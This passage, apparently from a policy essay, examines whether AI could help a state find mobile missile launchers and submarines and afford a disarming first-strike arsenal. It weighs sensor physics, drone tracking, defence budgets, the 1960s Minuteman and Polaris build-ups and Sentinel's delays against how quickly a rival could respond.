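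Pimpale concludes that a state could already build a satellite constellation to track lorries across a whole country, without any lead in AI. AI would mainly make the satellites cheaper and analyse their images. The analysis matters because a country has far more lorries than launchers. If 100,000 heavy lorries were on the roads and software misidentified one in 1,000 as a launcher, it would report 100 false launchers, compared with China's 132 real ones. Reducing the error rate to one in 10,000 would cut the false reports to ten.

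Even with more satellites, an attacker could still fail to find or hit some mobile launchers. Mountains block radar that views the ground at an angle, so some deep valleys would stay hidden, and the defender could build tunnels and decoys. A missile from another continent also takes about half an hour to arrive, long enough for a launcher to drive another 20 kilometres.

Pimpale suggests using lasers in orbit to detect the exhaust of launchers hidden under mesh that blocks radar. He gives MERLIN and MethaneSAT as existing examples, but MERLIN has not flown yet and MethaneSAT carried no laser. China's Daqi-1 satellite has measured carbon dioxide with a laser since 2022. A launcher that burned 100 litres of diesel an hour in a light wind would raise the carbon dioxide in the air above it by roughly one part in 25,000, if the exhaust spread over a width of 100 metres. Daqi-1's designers aimed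 for an accuracy of about one part in 400. Averaging n measurements reduces random error only by a factor of √n, so closing that gap would take nearly 4,000 measurements of the same exhaust before the wind blew it away. Nitrogen oxides might be easier to detect, because clean air contains very little of them.

### Listening for submarines

Sound travels much farther through seawater than light or radio waves do, so navies mostly hunt submarines by listening. The usual method is passive sonar, an array of underwater microphones that makes no noise of its own. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites a Chinese naval study of how far away two American systems could hear Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, a gap 250 kilometres wide between Japanese islands:

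| American system | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed by a ship | 1 to 6 km | 3 to 49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5 to 63 km | 50 to 90 km |

A submarine on patrol moves slowly, so the shorter ranges matter most. Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, uses a range of 10 kilometres to estimate how long a search would take. He imagines five Russian or Chinese submarines, each somewhere in its own area of 600,000 square kilometres, and two American attack submarines searching each area at 10 kilometres an hour. For n searchers moving at speed v, each sweeping a strip of width w, the chance of finding a moving target in area A within time t is

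1 − e^(−nvwt/A).

With these numbers, the searchers need about 180 days for a 95 per cent chance of finding a given submarine. They have a 77 per cent chance of finding all five in that time, but only about a 10 per cent chance in 60 days. These estimates favour the searchers because Stefanick assumes that the sonar detects every submarine within range and gives no false alarms, and that nobody interferes with the search.

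Search time falls in proportion to the number of searchers. A thousand undersea drones in place of the ten attack submarines would need less than two days. So searching is also limited by cost, as long as each drone has the same detection range as an attack submarine. If that range were only one kilometre, the thousand drones would need 18 days.

AI could extend sonar's range by picking out fainter sounds. If it let a sonar detect a sound a quarter as strong, and sound spread evenly in all directions, the range would double. But Stefanick reports that background noise in the deep South China Sea varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, far more than that fourfold gain in sensitivity. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) also examined quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection,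 and that it would do so gradually.

The case for cheap hardware is stronger with active sonar, which sends out a loud pulse and listens for the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. Pimpale gives a range of about 50 to 100 kilometres for low-frequency systems, though the exact figures are secret. At those ranges, covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take between about 320 and 1,300 sonars, a number that a rich state could plausibly afford. The range is much shorter in some important seas. Stefanick gives 3.5 to 5 kilometres for a higher-frequency system in the shallow Yellow Sea, where Chinese submarines probably patrol. A pulse also carries much farther than a usable echo, so a submarine would hear the sonar before the sonar detected it, and other states would know that someone was hunting submarines. That would ruin a surprise attack, though it might suit a state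 that wanted to threaten its rival openly.

### Wakes, magnetism and neutrinos

Satellites could search the open ocean even if no one knew roughly where a submarine was. Seawater stops radar, so a radar satellite would have to detect the wake that a submerged submarine is claimed to leave on the surface.

A moving submarine makes ordinary waves, as a ship does. In standard wave theory, depth weakens them by a factor of e^(−gd/U²), where d is the submarine's depth, U is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a submarine 50 metres down, the factor is about 1 per cent at 20 knots and about 10^−32 at 5 knots. A submarine on patrol therefore makes no ordinary wave that any radar could detect.

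Radar might still detect a weaker effect. The submarine stirs the layers of warmer and colder water around it and sets off slow internal waves between them. These waves can cause faint currents at the surface, which bunch up or smooth out the small ripples that reflect radar. Stefanick cites Chinese simulations in which radar could detect the effect in favourable conditions, but the chance of detection fell sharply if the submarine was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. He finds no evidence that a radar satellite could reliably detect a slow, deep submarine without many false alarms.

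False alarms could make even a fairly sensitive radar useless. If a radar checked 10 million square kilometres of ocean every hour, in squares one kilometre across, and one square in 10,000 gave a false alarm, the attacker would get 1,000 false alarms an hour, and perhaps ten real submarines. More satellites would help rule out alarms caused by random noise, but they would still detect wakes from ships and internal waves from tides, which also cause false alarms.

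Pimpale proposes reducing false alarms by combining several kinds of sensor, which is largely a software problem. If two sensors each gave a false alarm in one square in 10,000, and for unrelated reasons, both would give one in the same square only once in 100 million squares. The 1,000 false alarms an hour would fall to one every ten hours. This is the best argument that AI could help find submarines. However, if each sensor caught half of the real submarines, both would catch only a quarter of them. Combining sensors also works only if each can detect something on its own.

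A submarine's steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field. According to Stefanick, ordinary instruments can detect this distortion from about one kilometre away, and some researchers claim six kilometres for quantum sensors. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting it from six kilometres instead of one takes an instrument 216 times as sensitive. Even with a six-kilometre range, the attacker would need about 27,000 sensors to cover the roughly three million square kilometres where Chinese submarines operate, and many would have to work close to the Chinese coast.

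Pimpale raises the speculative possibility of detecting submarines by their neutrinos, particles that nuclear reactors emit in huge numbers and that no shielding can stop. He estimates that a submarine's reactor may emit 10^18 a second, but almost all of them would also pass straight through a detector. Japan's Super-Kamiokande, a tank holding 50,000 tonnes of water, would catch about one every six weeks from a submarine 100 kilometres away. Pimpale points to a newer method that might in theory be 10,000 times better at catching them. That could shrink the tank to five tonnes, but the smaller tank would still catch only one neutrino every six weeks. He also discusses quantum effects that might increase the catch far more, but acknowledges that nobody knows whether they are physically possible.

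### Lasers through water

Blue and green light can pass through a good deal of seawater. A satellite could fire laser pulses at the ocean and time the reflections, since light that bounced off a submarine would return sooner than light from deeper water. This method, called lidar, works at any submarine speed. Pimpale writes that it can detect submarines down to 200 metres, and that China is developing a system to reach 500 metres.

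Water weakens the light on the way down and again on the way up. The fraction that survives a round trip to depth d is

e^(−2kd),

where k measures how quickly the water dims the light. Standard tables that go back to the Swedish oceanographer Nils Jerlov put k for blue light at about 0.02 per metre in the clearest ocean water. It is often 0.05 in less clear ocean and 0.1 or more near coasts. The surviving fraction is then:

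| k, per metre | 100 metres | 200 metres | 500 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 490 million |
| 0.05 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 490 million | 1 in 5 × 10^21 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 490 million | 1 in 2 × 10^17 | 1 in 3 × 10^43 |

Little of the surviving light would reach the satellite, because it scatters in all directions. Stefanick cites a model in which a space lidar needs pulses of about one joule, while five joules is close to the limit for eye safety. A satellite 500 kilometres up might fire a one-joule pulse at a hull 200 metres deep that reflects 5 per cent of the light, and collect the returning light with a one-square-metre telescope mirror. If the whole pulse hit the hull, about 50 photons would return in the clearest water, before losses in the air and at the surface. With k at 0.05, the telescope would catch about one photon every 3,000 pulses.

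So 200 metres is just about conceivable in the clearest water and unrealistic in most other places, while 500 metres looks infeasible from orbit even in the clearest water. A stronger laser would add little depth, since ten times the power gains about 58 metres if k is 0.02 and 12 metres if it is 0.1. The Yellow Sea is nowhere deeper than 140 metres, so a submarine there could not dive below Pimpale's limit, but the water is too murky for that to help.

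Stefanick reports that clouds, which block the laser, cover between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Pimpale replies that an attacker could wait for a clear day. If the sky over each of five submarines were clear 40 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would be under clear sky at once only 1 per cent of the time. Submarines close together would share the same weather, which would improve the attacker's odds.

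Even in clear water and good weather, the attacker would need about 200,000 satellites carrying lasers to check 10 million square kilometres of ocean once an hour. A satellite moves at about seven kilometres a second, so if its laser searched a strip 100 metres wide, it would cover 0.7 square kilometres a second. At that rate, the search would require about 4,000 satellites overhead at any moment. The total is much larger because most of the satellites would be elsewhere, as with the orbiting interceptors. Cheaper production could reduce the cost of the satellites, but the clarity of the water would still limit how deep their lasers could search.

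### Drones that follow submarines

If sensors detected a submarine only occasionally, the attacker would have to follow it until the strike. Attack submarines did this in the Cold War, but the United States had 50 of them in 2022, compared with 96 in 1985, and would need them for other tasks in a war. Pimpale therefore expects undersea drones to do most of this tracking.

Limited energy and speed would make it hard for a drone to follow a submarine. Stefanick describes a Chinese study of a large drone with an improved power system, which could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour (about 12 days) or 560 kilometres at 19 kilometres an hour (about 30 hours). Following a submarine for a 75-day patrol would take six such drones in turn at the lower speed, or about 60 at the higher speed. The submarine could also outrun the drone, though doing so would make the submarine noisier.

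Diesel engines would give a drone more range but are loud. Pimpale suggests small reactors or radioisotope generators, which make electricity from the heat of radioactive decay. The generator on NASA's Curiosity rover produced about 110 watts at first, while a large drone would need a few kilowatts. Stefanick thinks a drone with a quiet reactor would cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

A small drone listening for a submarine has a short microphone array close to its own noisy machinery. Passive sonar also gives only the direction of a sound. To work out the distance, the drone has to change position and compare directions, which is difficult unless it is faster and more agile than the submarine. AI could plan those movements better, and Pimpale considers a capable tracking system for a fairly small drone highly plausible, but AI would not make the drone faster.

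Radio barely penetrates seawater, so drones have to either signal to one another by sound, which the submarine may hear, or surface to use radio. Stefanick assumes that a drone could call a replacement from 10 kilometres away. If the submarine could go anywhere in 10 million square kilometres, a replacement would have to wait at every point of a grid with 10-kilometre spacing, which would take 100,000 drones. He notes that this number depends on the signal's range, not the drone's.

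It may be cheaper for several drones to follow the submarine together, with one at a time surfacing to report their position by satellite. Ships could then send replacements to the right place, and the attacker would need perhaps dozens of drones for each submarine. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* also suggests surfacing to send reports, since real-time communication from deep water remains a distant prospect. The plan's weak points are the drones' speed and ability to detect sound, and buying more drones would improve these only a little.

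Stefanick's 100,000 drones would cost more than $12 trillion at the price of Boeing's Orca, the American navy's largest undersea drone. GAO reported in 2022 that the Orca programme was at least $242 million, or 64 per cent, over its original estimate and at least three years late. Those figures imply a total of about $620 million for five drones, or $124 million each including development. Even at a tenth of that price, 100,000 drones would cost $1.2 trillion. Smaller drones are cheaper and can arrive sooner. In September 2025 Australia ordered dozens of Anduril's Ghost Sharks for A$1.7 billion, which suggests tens of millions of dollars each, including support.

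China also has large drones. Sullivan (2026) counts at least three HSU-100s in images of a military parade. They are about 15 metres long, carry sonar along their sides and have no weapons. Horowitz (2026) testified to a US congressional commission that China wants to challenge American submarines with new technology but cannot yet do so. He thinks China could still lead in fielding such systems over the next 10 to 15 years, because it has more industrial capacity and is more willing to accept imperfect equipment.

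### What the specialists expect

Stefanick expects American submarines at sea to remain essentially invulnerable for at least 20 years. He thinks Russian and Chinese submarines can survive too, because new sensors work better near the defender's own coast, where the defender can connect them to the shore and protect them. Sanchez also thinks a serious threat to submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

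Pimpale, the clearest dissenter, thinks a state with a large enough lead in AI could build the necessary surveillance in two to four years. He grants that Stefanick may be right about technology that both sides share, but argues that AI could put one side many years ahead. This is a good objection to forecasts that assume both sides improve together. It has less force against arguments based on how light dims in water or how a magnetic field fades with distance, because these effects would be the same for both sides.

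Other writers think submarines may become easier to find, but do not accept so short a timetable. Finabel (2026), a body through which European armies cooperate, thinks new sensors, drones and computing may help break the long stalemate between submarines and their hunters. A panel at the Australian National University thought in 2020 that the oceans were at least likely to become transparent by the 2050s, according to *See-through seas*. But Rear Admiral Charles Richard, then the US Navy's director of undersea warfare, wrote in *The Mirage of A Transparent Ocean* (2016) that a transparent ocean had already been "the next big thing" for decades.

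How easily sensors could find submarines also depends on whose submarines they are, as Cote (2019) points out. American submarines patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of deep ocean, so China would first have to find them. China is building a five-layer sensor network, according to Defense One's *China’s burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, but the Hoover Institution judges that American submarines are still good at evading detection. The United States knows roughly which seas Chinese submarines use, but would have to search there among Chinese ships, aircraft and seabed sensors.

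### What cheaper hardware would solve

| Task | Main limit | What cheaper hardware would do |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking launchers on open roads | Number of radar satellites | Solve most of it |
| Searching a known sea area with passive sonar | Number of searchers and how far each can hear | Shorten the search greatly if drones can hear well |
| Covering deep ocean with active sonar | Number of sonars, and loss of secrecy | Possibly solve it, but in full view |
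| Detecting slow, deep submarines by radar | Faintness of the wake | Very little |
| Detecting submarines by laser below 200 metres | Dimming of light in water | Almost nothing |
| Following a submarine for months | Energy, speed, hearing and communication | Provide more drones, but not much better ones |

Outsiders can be most certain about the laser, because k is public and nobody can classify it. They know much less about sonar. Whether it can find a submarine depends on how much noise that submarine makes and how well the particular array can detect it. Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory that works for the US Navy, checks its models of submarine detection in full-scale sea tests but does not publish the results. Outsiders' certainty about detecting wakes by radar falls in between, because published studies show a weak effect but governments may have better data.

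This secrecy makes it hard to judge even how well the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines during the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, later told interviewers that his staff could "do a body count" of Soviet missile submarines and knew exactly where they were, in port or at sea. But Winter-Levy says that American tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. Both could be right if the navy usually knew where the submarines were but could not count on knowing at any given moment. A retired American naval intelligence officer testified in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were no longer loud enough for the navy to be sure of finding them once a crisis had begun.

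## Budgets and the speed of past nuclear build-ups

An attacker would have to buy sensors, interceptors and missiles at the same time, while still paying for the rest of its armed forces. Haelig and Sheers (2025) report in *Stuck in the Cul-de-Sac*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the Pentagon requested $961.6 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. About 40 per cent of that, $384.3 billion, was for developing and buying weapons. The Pentagon's own breakdown lists about $205 billion for procurement and $179 billion for research, development and testing.

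China's official defence budget for 2026 is about 1.9 trillion yuan, or roughly $275 billion. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China spends 40 to 90 per cent more than it announces. China seldom publishes a breakdown, but according to its 2019 defence white paper, equipment, including research and purchases, made up 41 per cent of spending in 2017. The same share of the 2026 budget would be about $113 billion. That money buys more in China, where wages are lower and many materials cost less.

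### A low and a high total

The table below shows the cost of one version of the arsenal at two sets of prices, with the same quantities in both columns.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 orbiting interceptors | $20 billion | $2,200 billion |
| 3,200 ground-based interceptors | $16 billion | $290 billion |
| 1,000 accurate missiles | $20 billion | $214 billion |
| 1,600 radar satellites | $16 billion | $160 billion |
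| 500 undersea drones | $6 billion | $62 billion |
| Total | $78 billion | about $2,900 billion |

The interceptor prices are the lowest and highest from the earlier estimates. The low missile price is that of the old Minuteman III, and the high price is the average for its replacement, Sentinel, including silos. The satellite prices, $10 million and $100 million each, are guesses. The drone costs cover 50 drones for each of ten submarines, at either a tenth of the Orca's price or its full price.

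Spread over five years, the low total is about $16 billion a year, or 4 per cent of what the Pentagon requested to develop and buy weapons in 2026. The United States and China could clearly afford that. The high total is $585 billion a year, one and a half times the American request and five times the Chinese equipment budget. If everything in the high column cost a tenth as much, as Pimpale forecasts, the total would fall to $59 billion a year, which is 15 per cent of the American request but about half of the Chinese budget.

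CBO's *Projected Costs of U.S. Nuclear Forces, 2025 to 2034* (2025) estimates that the United States will spend $946 billion on its nuclear forces over ten years, or about $95 billion a year. The low total is less than one year of that spending, and the high total is about three times the ten-year sum. CBO excludes missile defence from its estimate, so an attacker would also have to pay for its interceptors.

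Private companies already invest on this scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The low total is about a tenth of that, and the high total is four times that. But the companies expect their data centres to earn the money back, while a government would have to tax or borrow to pay for weapons, which bring in no revenue.

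A government could pay the high total if it had to. It would take a little under 2 per cent of American economic output each year for five years. The United States spends about 3 per cent of its output on defence today and spent about 9 per cent in the early 1960s. The cost would therefore prevent such a build-up in normal politics, but not necessarily in a national emergency.

### Why an affordable total can still fail

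Congress provides most defence money a year at a time. The Trump administration asked for about $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The administration wanted $350 billion of that through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget measures by a simple majority. The House Appropriations Committee called this plan "risky and uncoordinated". Congress had still not advanced the reconciliation package when the Senate's appropriators published their own bill, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for 2027 defense*.

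The fiscal year began on 1 October 2026 with no regular spending bills in place. A stopgap law funded military construction until 11 December, largely at the previous year's level, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). Under stopgap laws the Pentagon generally cannot start new programmes or raise production rates, and an attacker in a race would need to do both. A five-year programme with a 90 per cent chance of getting its full funding on time each year would have only a 59 per cent chance of getting it on time in all five.

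The administration asked for about $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in 2027, slightly more than a year's share of the low total. The Senate bill would provide $9.4 billion, even though the president strongly supports the programme. The bill also moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into ordinary spending, and Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* reports that the bill cuts shipbuilding and research to make room.

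Congress can commit money for several years at a time. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $40.6 billion for multiyear contracts for nine kinds of munition, including the PAC-3 MSE and THAAD. An attacker's programme could also be funded this way, but it would compete with these munitions for money and rocket motors.

It would also compete for money with the nuclear forces that the United States is already replacing. These take 11.8 per cent of the Pentagon's planned spending on developing and buying weapons over the decade, and CBO expects the share to peak at 13.2 per cent in 2031. Haelig and Sheers find that research spending has grown steadily since 2012 while procurement has stayed roughly flat, so many designs never reach production in useful numbers. Using AI to make engineering cheaper would help with research costs, but without more procurement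 money it could just add to the number of finished designs that are never built.

**Crews and maintenance.** The government has budgeted $817 billion for nuclear forces over the decade, 44 per cent of it for operating and maintaining them. The CBO estimate includes another $129 billion as an allowance for overruns. An attacker would also need people to run its satellites, guard its silos and service its drones, though AI could do some of this work. At the high price, replacing the orbiting interceptors every five years would cost an average of $440 billion a year, nearly half of the American defence budget.

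**Full order books.** When suppliers are already working at capacity, part of any extra money goes on higher prices. Economists describe this with the elasticity of supply, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1 per cent. If ε is constant, a budget k times as large buys

k^(ε/(1 + ε))

times as many weapons. With ε at 0.5, doubling the budget buys only 26 per cent more, and a tenfold budget buys little more than twice as many. With ε at 3, doubling the budget buys 68 per cent more. Supply becomes more elastic as companies build new plants, so a patient buyer gets much better value than a hurried one. Some industries adjust very slowly. Haelig and Sheers think more money for shipbuilding would not produce a larger American navy for five to ten years, because the shipyards have such a backlog.

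### Minuteman and Polaris

The American build-up of 1956 to 1967 is the best-known case of a rich state building missiles as fast as it could. It centred on two missiles, Polaris for submarines and Minuteman for silos. Both burned solid fuel, so crews could launch them within minutes and did not have to handle dangerous liquids.

The Navy got approval for Polaris in December 1956. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the Navy brought the planned date for the first submarine forward from 1963 to 1960. The George Washington left on the first patrol on 15 November 1960 with 16 missiles, less than four years after approval. By April 1967 the Navy had commissioned 41 of these submarines:

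| | Submarines commissioned | Missile tubes added |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 and 1960 | 3 | 48 |
| 1961 | 3 | 48 |
| 1962 | 3 | 48 |
| 1963 | 7 | 112 |
| 1964 | 13 | 208 |
| 1965 | 4 | 64 |
| 1966 | 7 | 112 |
| 1967 | 1 | 16 |

The Air Force got approval for the Minuteman missile in February 1958, first flew it in February 1961 and put the first one on alert in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. It had about 20 in service at the end of 1962 and 800 by the middle of 1965, a rate of more than 300 a year. The thousandth was in place by the spring of 1967.

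Both programmes therefore reached their first deployment in under five years, within Pimpale's range of two to five. But his range is for fielding at scale, and the complete forces took nine and ten years. The limit on numbers was partly a choice, since Defence Secretary Robert McNamara stopped Minuteman at 1,000 although some Air Force commanders wanted several times as many.

At the 1964 rate of roughly 500 missiles a year, an attacker could add 1,000 accurate missiles in two years, but building 100,000 interceptors would take nearly two centuries. Comparing by weight is fairer, because each interceptor would weigh about one tonne, while a Minuteman weighed about 29 and a Polaris about 15. The United States put around 12,000 tonnes of these missiles into service in 1964. At that rate, building 100,000 tonnes of interceptors would take about eight years.

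Nuclear forces took about 17 per cent of the Pentagon's budget in 1962, according to its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. That share also paid for bombers and older missiles, so Minuteman and Polaris together took less. The same share of the 2026 budget would be about $164 billion a year, or $820 billion over five years. The five-year sum would cover the low total ten times over, but only about 28 per cent of the high one.

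Money was only one reason for the speed. President Eisenhower gave long-range missiles the highest national priority in 1955, so their builders got first claim on scarce materials and workers. A special Navy office under Rear Admiral William Raborn ran the Polaris missile programme, and General Bernard Schriever led a similar organisation for the Air Force. The Pentagon also cut the number of committees that reviewed Schriever's plans.

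Engineers worked on the missiles, their factories and their bases at the same time. The Air Force began digging the first Minuteman silos in March 1961, a month after the missile's first test flight. The Navy saved time on the submarine George Washington by cutting an attack submarine already under construction in two and adding a missile section. The government also paid for several missile types at once, and by 1965 it had retired all its Atlas and Titan I missiles, only a few years after building their launch sites.

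The builders accepted that some of the weapons would perform poorly. The first Polaris had a shorter range than the Navy wanted. In the mid-1960s weapons designers found that a safety device in the Polaris warhead could corrode, and later accounts suggest that most warheads of one version might have failed to explode. These weapons could still deter the Soviet Union, which could not know which ones would fail. An attacker planning to disarm its enemy could not accept such a fault, so copying the parallel work of the 1960s would be safer for it than copying the tolerance for unreliable weapons.

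The Soviet Union had a secure second strike by 1969, despite the American build-up. It had only a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962, but by 1969 it had more than 1,000, many in hardened silos, as well as a new class of missile submarines. The large American lead lasted only a few years, even though the Soviet economy was perhaps half the size of the American one. The United States built up its forces largely to protect its own ability to retaliate, so the build-up is better evidence of how fast a state can build missiles than of how it would fare in trying to disarm a rival.

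### Sentinel

Sentinel will replace Minuteman III, the latest version of the 1960s missile. The programme started in September 2016, and the Air Force planned to have the first missiles in service in 2029. It now expects them in the early 2030s, according to Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026). On that schedule, Sentinel will take about 15 years to enter service, compared with less than five for the original Minuteman.

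GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) put the Sentinel missile's first flight in March 2028, about four years late. But in December 2026 the manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, announced that the Air Force had approved starting flight tests in 2027, according to *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*, a report by the Russian news agency Interfax. Because of the delays, some Minuteman III missiles may have to stay in service until 2050.

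The cost has risen from $78 billion to at least $141 billion, both in 2020 dollars. The Pentagon chose the higher figure in July 2024 as the price of a restructured programme, after costs had been heading for about $160 billion. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* (2026) reported in September that newer figures were not ready. CBO breaks down the first part of the increase, in billions of 2020 dollars:

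| | 2020 plan | December 2023 estimate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, development and testing | 23.0 | 28.9 | 5.9 |
| Procurement | 47.9 | 57.7 | 9.8 |
| Military construction | 6.9 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| Operation and maintenance | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 77.7 | 106.4 | 28.7 |

Construction accounts for 42 per cent of this increase and research for 21 per cent. If AI had done all the research, development and testing for free, the programme would still have cost $77.5 billion, almost exactly the original price of the whole programme. The 2024 review added another $34 billion. The Pentagon has not published the same breakdown for that sum, but the review found that most of the recent growth came from silos, launch centres and the changeover between missiles rather than the new missile itself.

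The Air Force had planned to refit the 450 existing Minuteman silos for the Sentinel missile, but it found asbestos, lead paint and uneven concrete, and some silos had tilted. Sentinel is also larger than Minuteman. The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* (2026) says the service decided to build new silos instead to avoid the unpredictable costs and dangers of digging out and refitting silos that all differ.

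The US Air Force needs more land for its new Sentinel missile silos. The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos* reports that in October 2026 the Air Force began a second environmental review, which should end in the spring of 2028. The plan includes up to 30 new silo sites at one base and up to 60 at two others. Northrop Grumman also lists 24 launch centres and about 8,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. Air Force Global Strike Command has had to ask landowners for access to survey and value their property before any building starts.

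### Technical and institutional delay

Some of Sentinel's problems are technical. GAO found that software development was slow and that the Air Force and Northrop Grumman had still not settled the software's design or how to measure progress on it. AI could probably help more with the software than with any other part of the programme, once people had agreed on what it must do.

That agreement has been hard to reach. Brigadier General William Rogers, who ran the Air Force's long-range missile programmes, said the service had started designing the silo and launch centre before fixing the detailed requirements because it wanted to go fast. "It didn't work the way we had hoped," he said, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), and the Air Force had to go back and settle the requirements. Doing such work in parallel had gone better in the 1960s.

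AI would make that gamble cheaper. If engineers could redo a silo design in weeks, starting early and being wrong would cost little, provided that nobody had yet poured the concrete. The table shows what AI could do about each main cause of delay:

| Cause of delay | Type | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Slow software development | Technical | Most of the programming and much of the testing |
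| Requirements not settled before design | Institutional | The redesign, but not the agreement |
| Old silos unsuitable for the new missile | Physical | The analysis of surveys, but not the inspections |
| Environmental review | Institutional | Drafting and analysis, but not public consultation or fieldwork |
| Buying land | Institutional | Valuations and paperwork |
| Digging silos and laying cable | Physical | Little, unless AI also controls capable robots |

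The dates suggest that institutions caused much of the delay. Sentinel began four years before it entered full development in September 2020. In January 2024 the cost overrun triggered a legal review, after which the Pentagon withdrew its approval for full development. The Air Force hoped to regain it by the end of 2026. On that schedule, Sentinel will have spent about seven of its first ten years waiting for approval or trying to get it back. Engineers did useful work throughout those years, but the approval was the Pentagon's decision, however fast they worked.

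There are good reasons for some of this delay. Reviews protect landowners and catch mistakes, and the Air Force has to keep its old missiles on alert while it replaces them, which the builders of the first Minuteman sites did not have to do. General Dale White, who now oversees the programme, told Defense One (2026) that GAO's report did not reflect the programme's current state.

The Pentagon created White's job in August 2025 to shorten the institutional delay by giving one person authority over decisions that, according to the U.S. Air Force, several organisations used to make one after another. A year later it set up a construction task force for Sentinel. Eurasia Review's *Sentinel ICBM Program Gains Momentum* (2026) reports that the task force's commander compared it to the office that the Army's engineers opened in 1960 to build missile sites. Both changes copy 1960s practice and don't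 depend on AI.

China is the strongest evidence that modern missile construction can be fast. It started building its three new silo fields around 2020, and the Pentagon judged that it had probably finished at least 300 silos by the end of 2022. It was building in thinly populated desert, with no old missiles to keep on alert and no American-style review. But Haelig and Sheers report that China takes an average of seven years to deliver a new weapon, which is longer than Pimpale allows for the whole arsenal.

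Sentinel is a poor guide to the schedule for the orbiting interceptors, which account for most of the high total and need no silos. That schedule would depend more on factories, rocket motors and launches. For the parts on the ground, a government could save years by suspending reviews and taking land under emergency powers, if its public and courts allowed it. AI could then shorten the remaining design work, but an attacker without that political support would still have to wait for the reviews and the land.

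## Whether the defender could keep pace

A state that takes years to build a first-strike arsenal gives its rival years to react. Let B be the build time, which runs from the decision to build the arsenal to having enough of it in service. Let D be the time until the defender notices, and R the time it then needs to put an adequate response in place. The attacker gets an opening only if

B < D + R.

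Pimpale puts B at two to five years once a state has a sufficient AI lead. The lower end looks too short on his own figures, because he allows three to five years to build the missile defence that he thinks makes the plan viable. The figure could also be well above his range. An attacker that already made 1,000 interceptors a year, and expanded production as fast as recent makers of artillery shells, would need about seven and a half years to produce 100,000.

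To respond in time, the defender has to notice within B − R of the attacker's decision. Pimpale thinks decoys and covered roads would take a few months, so the table uses six months. The time for silos is based on how long China's recent silo construction took, and the time for a new weapon is the Chinese average that Haelig and Sheers report.

| Response | Time needed | Latest the defender can notice, if the build takes 3 years | If it takes 5 years |
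|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out more submarines and launchers | Days to weeks | Almost 3 years | Almost 5 years |
| Decoys and covered roads | 6 months | 2.5 years | 4.5 years |
| 300 more silos | About 3 years | At once | 2 years |
| A newly designed weapon | About 7 years | Too late | Too late |

The attacker therefore has to hide the build-up for most of its length, or find a way to defeat the quick responses.

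### What a rival would notice

Nobody could hide 100,000 interceptors, because launching them would take about 1,000 Starship flights and, as Pimpale concedes, interceptors of this kind are hard to disguise as anything else. The US president ordered Golden Dome publicly. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, points out that even if the United States built it in three years, as the administration optimistically estimates, a rival would have time to add warheads.

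Governments also react to much smaller signs. When the United States put a THAAD battery in South Korea to defend against North Korean missiles, China protested strongly, arguing that the system might help the Americans tell Chinese warheads from decoys. China's silo fields give some idea of how long a large building project stays secret. Independent researchers found the first field in commercial satellite images in mid-2021, a little over a year after work began, and American intelligence presumably knew sooner.

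Sensors are easier to hide. An attacker could put radars on satellites that appeared to belong to a commercial network. Better analysis may need no new hardware. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that if American AI suddenly became much better at interpreting data the United States already collects, other states might not know. D could then be longer than B, in which case even a response that took only a week would come too late.

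An attacker would have the best chance of surprise if it secretly developed new sensors and built no interceptors. It could then learn where most of its rival's launchers and submarines were, but it could not stop the missiles its strike missed. If it also built interceptors, the rival would see them and would probably start hiding its launchers better, even if it knew nothing about the new sensors.

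### Responses that stay cheap

The fastest response uses weapons the defender already has. Suppose Russia has two submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying both is 90 per cent. If Russia sends out eight, the chance of destroying them all falls to 66 per cent. This would increase maintenance and tire crews, and Russia could not keep eight of its 11 available submarines at sea for long.

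Crews of mobile launchers could more than double the area an attacker had to search after each gap between satellite passes by driving at 60 kilometres an hour instead of 40. Winter-Levy gives this as an example of a response that needs no advanced technology, though he adds that it makes accidents more likely.

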